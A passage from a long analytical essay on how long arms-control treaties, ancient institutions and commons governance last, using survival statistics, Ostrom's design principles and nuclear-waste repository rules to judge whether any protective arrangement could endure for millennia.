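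| Biological Weapons Convention | Possession of biological weapons | 1975 | 51 years old | Still in force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | US and Soviet medium-range missiles | 1988 | Ended 2019, aged 31 | The US withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Possession of chemical weapons | 1997 | 29 years old | Still in force |
| Ottawa landmine convention | Anti-personnel mines | 1999 | 27 years old | In force; five states left in 2025–26 |
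| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 2011 | Ended 2026, aged 15 | Its term ran out |

These agreements had been in force for a total of about 629 years, and four had ended. If a treaty in force is equally likely to end in any year, whatever its age, that chance is 0.64% a year and the mean lifetime is about 157 years. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which does not need that assumption, is that 58% of such treaties last beyond 31 years. The estimate stays at 58% after that because none of the five treaties older than 31 years has ended.

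Eleven treaties are too few for a precise estimate of how long arms-control treaties last. The 95% confidence interval for the mean lifetime runs from about 61 to 577 years, so the chance of a treaty lasting 1,000 years could be anywhere from 1 in 12 million to 18%. Even with a mean of 577 years, the chance of lasting 10,000 years is only about 1 in 33 million. Rush-Bagot alone accounts for a third of the treaty-years, and without it the estimated mean falls to about 105 years.

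Which treaties are counted matters just as much. The mean would fall from 157 years to about 94 if the sample included three other nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow: the SALT I Interim Agreement (1972–77), START I (1994–2009) and the Moscow Treaty (2003–11). The endings also aren't independent, because the ABM, INF and New START treaties all depended on relations between the same two countries.

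### How often states leave, and on what terms

In *Exiting Treaties*, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, or about 26 a year. He concluded that withdrawals are infrequent but much more common than most lawyers had supposed. A count using a narrower definition of exit gives 572 unilateral exits between 1945 and 2010, compared with 74,255 ratifications, or fewer than 1 exit per 100 ratifications.

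A large treaty can lose members even if each one is unlikely to leave. NPT members have a combined total of roughly 8,000 years of membership, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. That is a withdrawal rate of about 0.01% a year per member. With around 190 members, it implies a departure about once every 40 years. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon three years after its announcement.

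Two-party treaties are also more fragile because either side can end them by leaving. This partly explains why three of the four endings in the table are of treaties between Washington and Moscow.

Helfer found six kinds of exit rule. A treaty may let states leave at any time, only after a fixed number of years, only at set intervals, or only on one particular occasion. It may release them automatically when they join a later agreement, or it may not mention leaving at all. Helfer (2010) writes in *Exiting Custom* that if a treaty doesn't mention leaving, the law presumes that a state may not withdraw. The Geneva Protocol has no rule on leaving.

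Most treaty exit clauses don't require a state to give reasons for leaving, but those in arms-control treaties often do. Under the ABM Treaty, a party could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The departing state made that judgement itself, so the clause required it to explain its withdrawal but hardly restricted its ability to withdraw.

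Treaty drafters, like constitution drafters, face a trade-off. Helfer argues that an easy exit attracts more members and may let them accept deeper commitments. But it also tempts them to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, which gives their partners less reason to invest in complying. A very strict exit rule may prevent agreement, or lead states to break the treaty if compliance becomes more burdensome than they expected.

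Some treaties have a limited term instead. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos explains such terms as trial periods, which let governments learn how an agreement works before they commit for longer. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the NPT to be permanent, but West Germany and Italy, among others, were unwilling to renounce nuclear weapons forever. The treaty therefore began with a 25-year term, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

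The Washington Naval Treaty ended at the end of 1936, the earliest date its terms allowed. It set the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Any of the five could end the treaty for all of them on that date by giving two years' notice. Many Japanese naval officers resented the lower ratio, and Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline.

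### Planned expiry: New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It had a term of ten years and allowed a single extension of up to five. The two governments used that extension in 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, though it said it would still respect the limits. Only a new agreement could have kept binding limits in place after February 2026, and the two governments did not negotiate one.

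President Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Soon after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In July, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said Washington had confirmed it was ready to return stored warheads to service and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons, according to *Gatilov* (Mamrov, 2026), a report for the Russian state broadcaster.

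Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

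China is a large part of the difficulty. Trump wants it to join the next treaty, but it has little more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have over 5,000. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that this gives China less reason to accept limits. In one small sign of movement, Xi's statement before the talks did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

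An earlier gap between nuclear treaties lasted 14 months, from START I's expiry in December 2009 until New START entered into force. There were no inspections during that time, but the United States and Russia were already negotiating New START when START I expired. Ten months after New START's expiry, they have not begun talks on a replacement.

### Lawful withdrawal: the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles. If one side could shoot down the other's missiles, the other would probably build more, so limiting defences made it easier to limit missiles. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites, and a protocol of 1974 cut this to one.

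American concerns later shifted from Moscow to smaller countries with a few missiles, especially after North Korea launched a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998. On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, arguing that it prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states. Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

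The United States had followed the exit clause, but its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty still damaged other agreements. The next day, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to American missile defences. The end of one treaty can therefore make others more likely to end, much as one new constitution makes neighbouring countries more likely to replace theirs.

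### Cheating: the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, observed by each other's inspectors. The right to inspect lapsed in 2001.

The United States says that Russia began flight-testing the 9M729, a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in the late 2000s. It publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. Russia denied it, eventually giving the missile's range as 480 kilometres, and complained about American launchers in Romania. The dispute lasted more than four years, with no inspectors or court to settle the facts. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have prohibited.

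The United States may have had reasons beyond Russian cheating for withdrawing from the INF Treaty. American officials also pointed to China, which was not a party and had built many missiles in the banned range. If the United States had still wanted the limits for their own sake, it might have pressed longer for new inspections.

### New technology: the ban on bombing from balloons

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, delegates first favoured a permanent ban on dropping explosives from balloons and similar new inventions. Captain William Crozier, an American delegate, objected that balloons were then too inaccurate to be of much use, but that better aircraft might one day shorten battles. The conference settled on a five-year ban.

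The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and airships were also improving. When the conference met again in 1907, it renewed the ban, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not sign. An Italian pilot dropped bombs in Libya in 1911, and German airships began bombing London in 1915. The renewed ban was due to last until the end of a third peace conference, but the First World War prevented that conference, so the ban is formally still in force between the few countries that ratified it.

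Governments accepted the ban on bombing from the air when such bombing was almost useless, and several of the strongest abandoned it as soon as the technology improved. Early bans on other developing technologies may also be easy to accept but hard to keep.

### A rival outside the treaty: landmines

The Ottawa convention bans anti-personnel mines completely. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and that the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. The United States, China and Russia never joined.

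Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland joined the Mine Ban Treaty between 2003 and 2012, but reconsidered after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 (Delval and Rogers, 2025, *Legality and Reality*). Russia was using mines extensively in that war. In March 2025, ministers from Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving. The Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months after notice, the last on 20 February 2026. The five countries had been members for about 13 to 22 years.

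Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, describes the withdrawals from the treaty as the largest number from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The demining charity MAG urged the departing countries to keep observing the treaty's standards, but Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, criticises the scale of the Finnish purchase.

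The convention does not allow a country to withdraw during an armed conflict. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the convention, and the other members replied that the convention does not permit suspension. Ukraine is therefore still legally a member but does not accept that the rules currently bind it. The ban on wartime withdrawal may have hastened the other departures, since a country that fears an invasion has to leave before the fighting starts.

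Five of the Mine Ban Treaty's 166 members have left, or only 3%, and just over 160 countries still belong. But those that left had some of the strongest military reasons to want mines, so the percentage understates the damage. Mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

### In force but not obeyed

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and signed it in April 1972. Within two years its leaders had created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that concealed a much larger weapons programme. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the government blamed on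 contaminated meat.

American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the convention, but the convention has no inspectors. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, gave the first detailed inside account after defecting to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. The survival figures above include the convention's first 17 years in force as years of success, even though one of its main sponsors was running the largest biological weapons programme in history throughout that time.

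Judging treaties by compliance would shorten several other lifespans in the table. The Geneva Protocol would have lasted less than eight years, until Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935, and the INF Treaty would have ended roughly a decade earlier. That standard is too strict for most purposes, because a treaty can still restrain other members after one cheats. It is closer to right for weapons that could cause an existential catastrophe, because a single large secret programme might be enough to cause one.

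The NPT is legally secure, but its members struggle to agree on how to carry it out. After four weeks of talks, their 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under international safeguards. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional issue also deadlocked the conferences of 2015 and 2022.

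The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". That may be too gloomy, since the conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also failed to agree on a final document, and members in 2026 still expressed general support for the treaty. The attacks on Iran could do more lasting harm. Countries accept inspections partly to reassure others that they are not a threat, and they have less reason to do so if inspected sites may be bombed anyway.

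### What the oldest agreements have in common

An arms-control treaty can last even if the parties had not settled their disputes before signing it. The Rush-Bagot agreement limited Britain and the United States to a few small armed vessels on the Great Lakes, but they went on disputing parts of the Canadian border for decades. In November 1864, after Confederate raids from Canada, the United States gave notice that it would end the agreement, then withdrew the notice the following March. Relations improved later, which made the limits easy to keep. In Antarctica, seven countries have territorial claims that remain unsettled, and the Antarctic Treaty sets them aside.

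Easy verification also only partly explains why some treaties last. It helped Rush-Bagot, since warships on a lake are hard to hide, and the Antarctic Treaty lets its main members inspect any station at any time. But the INF Treaty and New START had unusually intrusive inspections, satellites could watch the missile-defence sites limited by the ABM Treaty, and all three treaties ended. The Geneva Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention have no routine inspections and are still in force. Governments may find it easier to remain in an unverified treaty because nobody can prove a breach that would force them to respond. Inspections are more useful for making a treaty effective than for keeping it in force. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, inspectors verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, the last of which the United States destroyed in 2023.

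Of the possible explanations for why some treaties last, the low military value of what they restrict fits the table best, though eleven cases are too few to rule out others. Every treaty in the table that limited the great powers' battleships, nuclear missiles or missile defences has ended. Antarctica had little strategic importance, and gas was of limited use against troops with masks. Members left the landmine convention when mines became valuable to them again.

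The NPT is the main exception, having lasted 56 years even though nuclear weapons are extremely valuable. But it lets five powers keep their weapons, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Many of the other members rely on a nuclear-armed ally or have no enemy that would make a bomb worth building. The treaty's age is weak evidence that the strongest states would give up a decisive weapon for that long.

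A treaty against the most dangerous technologies would probably have to limit something that great powers valued highly, and a treaty on pathogens would also need a way to detect work that is easy to conceal. Of the treaties in the table that limited the great powers' most valued weapons, the INF Treaty lasted longest, at 31 years. It would take more than 320 successive treaties of that length to cover 10,000 years, and each would have to be ready before the previous one ended.

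## Institutions that have lasted many centuries

Most of the treaties, constitutions and organisations described so far lasted decades, and the average premodern state lasted two or three centuries. A few institutions have lasted a thousand years or more. If anyone could work out what kept them going, people designing a protective arrangement might copy it. But some of them kept their names but gave up their original function, and any list of survivors leaves out the similar institutions that failed.

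### Thrones, states and universities

Catholic tradition dates the papacy, the office of the bishop of Rome, from St Peter in the first century. Many historians think a single bishop led Rome's Christians only from about the middle of the second. The office has continued ever since, though the popes' authority over other churches grew gradually. They gained a state in central Italy in the eighth century and lost it in 1870. The worst crisis began in 1378, when the same cardinals elected two rival popes within six months. From 1409 there were three. The Council of Constance deposed two of them and accepted the third's resignation. It elected Martin V in 1417, after Catholics had disagreed for 39 years about who was pope.

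The Japanese imperial house claims descent from an emperor enthroned in 660 BCE, and historians can trace the line with some confidence from the sixth century CE. It survived partly because emperors stopped governing. Regents held power from the ninth century, and military rulers called shoguns held it for most of the time between 1192 and 1868. When an emperor died in 1500, the court was so poor that his funeral had to wait more than 40 days, and his successor waited 21 years for a formal enthronement. After Japan's defeat in 1945, the American occupiers kept Emperor Hirohito on the throne because they feared unrest if they removed him. The family, title and rituals have continued, but an inspectorate that kept its name and procedures while losing its power would protect nobody.

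The Byzantine state was the eastern half of the Roman Empire, and its people called themselves Romans to the end. It lasted 1,123 years, counting from the dedication of Constantinople in 330 to the Ottoman conquest in 1453. Arab armies took Syria and Egypt in the seventh century, and the empire survived by reorganising its army and taxes. In 1204 crusaders captured Constantinople and installed an emperor of their own. Byzantine nobles set up a successor state at Nicaea, in what is now Turkey, and retook the city in 1261. Someone who treats the capture in 1204 as the end of the empire would count two states instead of one.

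Venice had elected leaders, called doges, from around 700. The early doges were close to monarchs, but the republic's councils gradually reduced them to supervised figureheads, so the title lasted much longer than the original form of government. In 1509 an alliance that included France, the pope and the Holy Roman Emperor took almost all of Venice's mainland territory. Venice recovered most of it by 1517, largely by splitting the alliance. In May 1797, with Napoleon's army nearby, Venice's Great Council voted to dissolve the republic, and that October France handed the city to Austria.

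Universities are the most common type of very old institution in the West. The American educator Clark Kerr counted about 85 Western institutions founded by 1520 that still existed in recognisable form, and 70 of them were universities. The University of Bologna dates its founding to 1088, a year that a committee chose in the nineteenth century. Teaching at Oxford had begun by 1096. Both universities still teach and award degrees, though Bologna began as guilds of students who hired their own professors. In 1209, after townspeople hanged some Oxford scholars, most of the teachers and students left, and some founded Cambridge. Oxford did not fully resume teaching until 1214.

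### Water in Valencia and pasture in Törbel

Some small institutions have kept their function more completely than any of these thrones or states. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied commons, which are resources such as pastures, forests and canals that a group manages jointly. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) described users who had avoided ruining their commons for centuries with rules they made themselves. Many economists had expected the users of a commons to ruin it, because each gains by taking more.

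On 29 May 1435, eighty-four farmers who drew water from two canals near Valencia approved written rules on who could take water, who maintained the canals and what fines offenders paid. Some of the practices they wrote down were older than the Christian conquest of 1238, so they had survived a change of rulers and religion. Ostrom estimated that farmers there had governed their canals for at least 550 years, and probably for nearly 1,000.

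Farmers on seven canals elect officials, who still meet as a water court outside the cathedral on Thursday mornings. The court decides disputes on the spot, without lawyers, and an official takes no part in deciding a dispute that involves his own canal. When water is short, farmers take turns in a fixed order. Each may take as much as he needs but may not waste any, while the next in line waits and watches.

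Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, has land records going back to 1224. In 1483 its residents founded an association to regulate their shared pasture and forest. A rule of 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed over the winter. The official who enforces it keeps half the fines. Cheating is hard because herders count the cows on arrival to work out each family's share of the cheese. Population growth in the nineteenth century put the greatest strain on the land, but the pasture has stayed productive. The winter rule was still in force when the anthropologist Robert Netting studied the village in the 1970s.

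### Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that the long-lived commons shared. In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009), she recalled spending weeks on the search and feeling like "a dope" for finding none. In Valencia, for example, the right to water belongs to the land, while farmers in nearby Alicante buy water at auction. She then looked for more general similarities and arrived at eight design principles.

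*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested the principles on 77 cases from later research. It split three principles into two parts each, then recorded whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. The last two columns below give the successes among cases with and without each principle. The totals vary because many of the studies did not cover every principle.

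| Principle | What it requires | Successes with it | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Clear membership | Everyone knows who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. Clear boundaries | The resource itself has known limits | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. Rules that fit local conditions | Limits on when, where, how and how much people take suit the resource | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. Fair shares | Users benefit in proportion to the labour, materials or money they contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
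| 3. Collective choice | Most people who live under the rules can help to change them | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| 4a. Monitoring | Someone checks the resource and the users' behaviour | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. Accountable monitors | The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
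| 6. Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Right to organise | Governments do not challenge the users' right to make rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Nested layers | In larger systems, small groups work within bigger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every principle is more common in the successful cases, though the evidence for nested layers falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. The principles also seem to work best together. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases with a stricter definition of success that also required users to trust each other and avoid conflict. Successful cases averaged 8.7 of the 11 items, compared with 4.3 for failures. All the cases with 10 or 11 succeeded.

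This is good evidence that the principles go with good management, but weaker evidence that they go with long life, because Cox and colleagues recorded the state of the resource and not the age of the institution. Ostrom's long-lived cases can't test the principles either, since she derived the principles from them. She did compare those cases with failed commons, none of which had more than three of the eight principles. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people who already trust each other may find it easier to hold meetings and appoint monitors.

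### Why canals are easier to govern than global risks

Ostrom's farmers and herders dealt with the same neighbours year after year and expected their children to do the same, so a good reputation was valuable. Suppose a farmer gains 10 units by stealing water once, but his neighbours then stop cooperating with him and he loses 1 unit at each later turn. If his turn comes about every two weeks, he will have lost more than he gained after about five months. When people face a dilemma only once, there are no later turns, and standard game theory predicts no cooperation. In experiments, people still typically contribute 40% to 60% of the ideal amount, but a protective arrangement would need nearly full compliance.

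In 1443, guards and farmers in Castellón, an irrigation area near Valencia with similar rules, reported 441 offences. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 farmers each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally, and that the records contain about 200 such thefts, or 0.8% of the opportunities. This is an excellent result for an irrigation system, where a stolen turn of water damages a few crops, but 200 violations a year of a ban on engineered pathogens could be disastrous.

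People who share a commons can also learn by trying a rule, seeing what happens to the grass and changing the rule the next year. They can treat a first offence as a warning, as in the Japanese villages where patrols took cash and sake from people who entered the forest early, while the worst offenders risked banishment. Neither method works for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Laboratory work is also much harder to watch than a neighbour's sluice gate, and most of the people safety rules protect live far away or have not been born yet.

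Scale is another difficulty. The commons in Ostrom's book had at most about 15,000 users, and each lay within a single country whose government could step in. Some parts of a protective arrangement could still resemble a commons. For example, small safety lapses in laboratories happen often enough for staff to learn from them, and neighbouring laboratories could inspect one another. These methods could not deal with a rare, deliberate violation by a powerful state.

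### How many would last by luck

Some institutions would last many centuries even if nothing about them favoured survival. Suppose 10,000 institutions all have the same constant chance of ending each year and a mean lifetime of 220 years, the figure for Arbesman's empires. By luck alone, about 106 of them would reach 1,000 years, 11 would reach 1,500 and one would reach 2,000.

Now suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 claim a sacred founder, and that this makes no difference to survival. About 96 of the 106 survivors will also claim one, and a historian who studied only the survivors might conclude that sacred institutions last. Including the failures would correct the mistake by showing that about 1% of institutions reached 1,000 years, whether or not they claimed a sacred founder.

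A real cause of long life would also show up in that comparison. If half of the institutions had a feature that raised their mean life to 300 years, about 178 of those 5,000 would reach 1,000 years, compared with 53 of the other 5,000. The feature would more than triple the chance of lasting 1,000 years, but 96% of the institutions with it would still not last that long.

Luck could easily account for Byzantium and Venice. If states lasted 220 years on average and their chance of ending in any given year did not depend on their age, about four or five in a list of 440, roughly the size of Kemp's dataset, would last at least 1,000 years. Luck is a weaker explanation for the papacy and the Japanese imperial house, unless they are the survivors of thousands of comparable offices and dynasties. Nobody knows how many bishoprics, cults and royal families should be counted.

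Historians have a fairly full list of Dutch commons that includes the failures, which is rare. Forsman, De Moor and colleagues (2020) studied more than 400 of them in *Eco-evolutionary perspectives on emergence, dispersion and dissolution of historical Dutch commons*. Most began between 1200 and 1700, and few ended before 1800. Dissolutions peaked around 1850, as governments across western Europe took over common land or sold it. A follow-up paper, *Comparisons of historical Dutch commons inform about the long-term dynamics* (Forsman, De Moor and colleagues, 2021), gives an average lifespan of 371 years for 351 commons, with a range of 9 to 1,110 years.

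That average of 371 years largely reflects how long before the nineteenth century each commons began. If the commons had faced the same chance of ending every year, the standard deviation of their lifetimes would also have been about 371 years. It was actually 200, as one would expect if most of them ended at about the same time. They were safe for centuries while governments left them alone, which is Ostrom's seventh principle, but had little defence once governments interfered.

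### Testing the possible causes

The evidence that a narrow task helps an institution last is mixed. Valencia's canals and the old technical organisations support the idea, but the commissions for the Danube, Elbe and Oder had the same narrow task as the Rhine commission and ended decades ago. Universities also have a fairly narrow task, yet their number in Europe fell from 143 in 1789 to 83 in 1815, after the French Revolution and Napoleon's wars. Among the Dutch commons, those that managed several kinds of resource lasted slightly longer than the more specialised ones. The papacy and the Byzantine state lasted many centuries with some of the broadest tasks of any institution.

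There is better evidence that institutions last when they have little worth seizing. Shoguns had no need to depose emperors who lacked land and armies, whereas Henry VIII of England closed about 800 monasteries between 1536 and 1540 and took their valuable estates. However, the value of what an institution holds can change. The Dutch commons occupied peat bogs and marshes that were hard to farm, and the government broke them up anyway. An institution meant to keep existential risk low could not easily protect itself this way, because control over dangerous technologies is well worth seizing.

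Adaptability helped Byzantium after the Arab conquests, but failing institutions also adapt. China's Qing dynasty abolished its ancient civil service examinations in 1905, allowed elected provincial assemblies in 1909 and fell in 1912. *Shared Patterns in Long-Term Dynamics of Commons as Institutions for Collective Action* (2020) examined almost 3,800 acts of rule-making in 18 European commons over seven centuries. Rule-making was intense at the start, slowed for a long period and then surged again at the end, possibly because users tried to respond to new challenges. If so, a burst of reform may help protect an institution, but it may equally be a sign that the institution is in danger.

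Having many sites protects an institution against local disasters, as when Oxford's scholars took their teaching to Cambridge. It did not save the hundreds of Dutch commons, because the same policy change affected all of them. Multiple sites are more useful when they are under separate authorities. When the pope suppressed the Jesuits, a Catholic religious order, in 1773, Catherine the Great refused to publish his decree in Russia. The Jesuits there carried on until another pope restored the whole order in 1814.

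Sacred status is common among the institutions that survived, and some proposals for guarding nuclear waste rely on a kind of priesthood. But it was also common among institutions that failed, and it seems to protect an institution mainly from people who revere it. Inca emperors claimed descent from the sun, but their empire was only about a century old when Spanish invaders killed Atahualpa in 1533. Ethiopia's 1955 constitution declared the emperor's person sacred, and army officers deposed him in 1974. Henry VIII closed England's monasteries even though they were considered sacred.

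Good rules of succession can shorten the gaps between leaders. After the cardinals took nearly three years to choose a pope, Gregory X ruled in 1274 that future electors should be locked in together and given less food as time went on. Delays continued for a while, but the vacancy in 2025 lasted only 17 days. Yet the rules did not prevent the election of two rival popes in 1378. The French monarchy had a clear rule of inheritance through the male line, but revolutionaries abolished the monarchy in 1792. Byzantium had no fixed rule of succession and lasted more than a thousand years despite dozens of usurpations.

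None of these six features reliably separates the survivors from the failures. Some may still lengthen an institution's life, like the hypothetical feature above that raised the mean from 220 to 300 years, but a handful of examples is too few to measure an effect of that size.

### Can anyone build one on purpose?

Experiments provide better evidence of cause than old institutions do, but they cover only a few years. EGAP's *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, a summary from a network of governance researchers, reports on trials in six countries. Community monitoring significantly reduced the use of shared resources, which supports Ostrom's fourth principle.

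Getting people to adopt a principle is a separate problem. In *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil*, researchers carefully introduced monitoring to 80 communities that increasingly depended on groundwater, but few took it up. Communities were less likely to do so where leaders or residents struggled to coordinate. The communities in Valencia and Törbel developed their rules over generations to solve problems they already had.

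Some institutions have lasted a thousand years, and the canals of Valencia suggest that an institution can keep doing much the same job for most of that time. But these cases don't show that anyone can design an institution to last that long, since none of the features above guarantees it and many founders who wanted permanence failed. Even the papacy, the oldest institution described here, is at most 2,000 years old, a fifth of 10,000 years.

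## Nuclear waste rules that assume institutions will fail

No institution has lasted 10,000 years, but some nuclear waste stays dangerous for much longer. Regulators have had to decide how far to rely on future governments to guard it. Under US rules, the designers of a repository may not count on guards or staff after the first 100 years, so the site itself has to protect people. The same approach could make protection against some existential risks depend less on institutions, but it is much weaker against dangers that people create on purpose.

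### Why spent fuel stays dangerous

Spent reactor fuel contains many radioactive substances, which decay at very different rates. Mraz (2018), in *Knowledge Preservation for Nuclear Waste Repositories*, gives half-lives (the time in which half of a substance decays) of about 30 years for caesium-137, 24,000 years for plutonium-239 and 15.7 million years for iodine-129. Only about a thousandth of the caesium is left after 300 years, but 75% of the plutonium remains after 10,000 years and about 6% after 100,000. The iodine hardly decays even in a million years, but its slow decay also means it gives off little radiation at any one time.

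Spent fuel fresh from a reactor would quickly kill an unshielded person standing next to it. Most of that penetrating radiation fades within a few centuries. After that, the main danger comes from swallowing or inhaling long-lived radioactive material, for example by drinking water from a contaminated well.

Reactors have produced almost 400,000 tonnes of spent fuel since the 1950s, and about two-thirds of it is in temporary storage, according to Euronews' *In Finland, the world's first facility to bury nuclear waste*. That fuel sits in pools or casks on the surface, where people have to guard it and eventually replace the containers. Edwin Lyman of the American non-profit Union of Concerned Scientists sees uncertainties in burying waste but prefers it to surface storage, which is more exposed to sabotage. Deep burial also offers passive safety, which means that materials and location provide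 the protection and people don't have to maintain it.

### Onkalo

Finland has built the first permanent repository for spent fuel, called Onkalo, on the island of Olkiluoto. The fuel will lie about 430 metres down in bedrock that is 1.9 billion years old. World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* describes the barriers around the fuel. It is held in a sealed canister made of iron for strength and copper to resist corrosion. The canister is surrounded by bentonite, a clay that swells when wet and so slows the movement of water. The tunnels are also filled with clay and sealed. If a canister leaks, the clay and rock should still hold back most of the radioactive material while it decays.

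The aim is to keep the fuel safe for at least 100,000 years and perhaps a million. Nobody can test a canister for that long, so the safety case depends on experiments, models and evidence from old rocks. Copper has been the most disputed barrier. In 2018 a Swedish court reviewing a similar design advised the government that questions about corrosion remained, but the government approved the project in 2022. It helps to have several barriers, but groundwater that differs from what was assumed could weaken both the copper and the clay.

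Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, published a positive safety assessment of the Onkalo spent fuel repository on 4 August 2026. Later that month the waste company Posiva drilled the first hole for a canister, 8.4 metres deep and 1.75 metres wide (Nuclear News, *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland's Onkalo repository*, 2026). The government granted the operating licence on 22 October. Posiva still can't bury any fuel until it finishes its tests and STUK inspects the site, and Posiva has given no starting date (World Nuclear News, *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository*, 2026).

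The licence covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in spent fuel, enough to fill about 3,300 canisters. Posiva expects to continue until the 2120s, then fill in the tunnels and hand responsibility to the Finnish state. Even a repository that needs no guards therefore needs a company, a regulator and funding for about a century, which is nearly as long as the 109 years Finland has been independent.

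### What the law assumes about institutions

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distinguishes active institutional controls, which need staff such as guards and site monitors, from passive ones, which rely on markers, records and land law. Under the *Assurance requirements* in the Code of Federal Regulations, active controls should continue for as long as practicable, but safety assessments may not count any benefit from them "for more than 100 years after disposal".

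The Code of Federal Regulations' *Active institutional controls* sets the same limit for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository 655 metres down in a salt bed in New Mexico. WIPP holds waste contaminated with plutonium and similar elements from the US nuclear weapons programme. The limit was still in force in August 2026, according to a copy of the EPA's guidance on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes regulations. The same guidance commits the federal government to keeping ownership of disposal sites, but designers may not rely on that commitment past the limit.

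Passive controls, such as markers and records, can count for longer. Under another WIPP rule, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Passive institutional controls*, the EPA may accept that these controls make intrusion less likely for up to "several hundred years", but it cannot accept that they rule intrusion out.

WIPP's barriers must keep releases within set limits for 10,000 years. The EPA considered this long enough to distinguish good sites from poor ones and short enough for reasonable geological predictions. Most of the plutonium-239 will remain after 10,000 years, so the period was not based on when the waste would become harmless.

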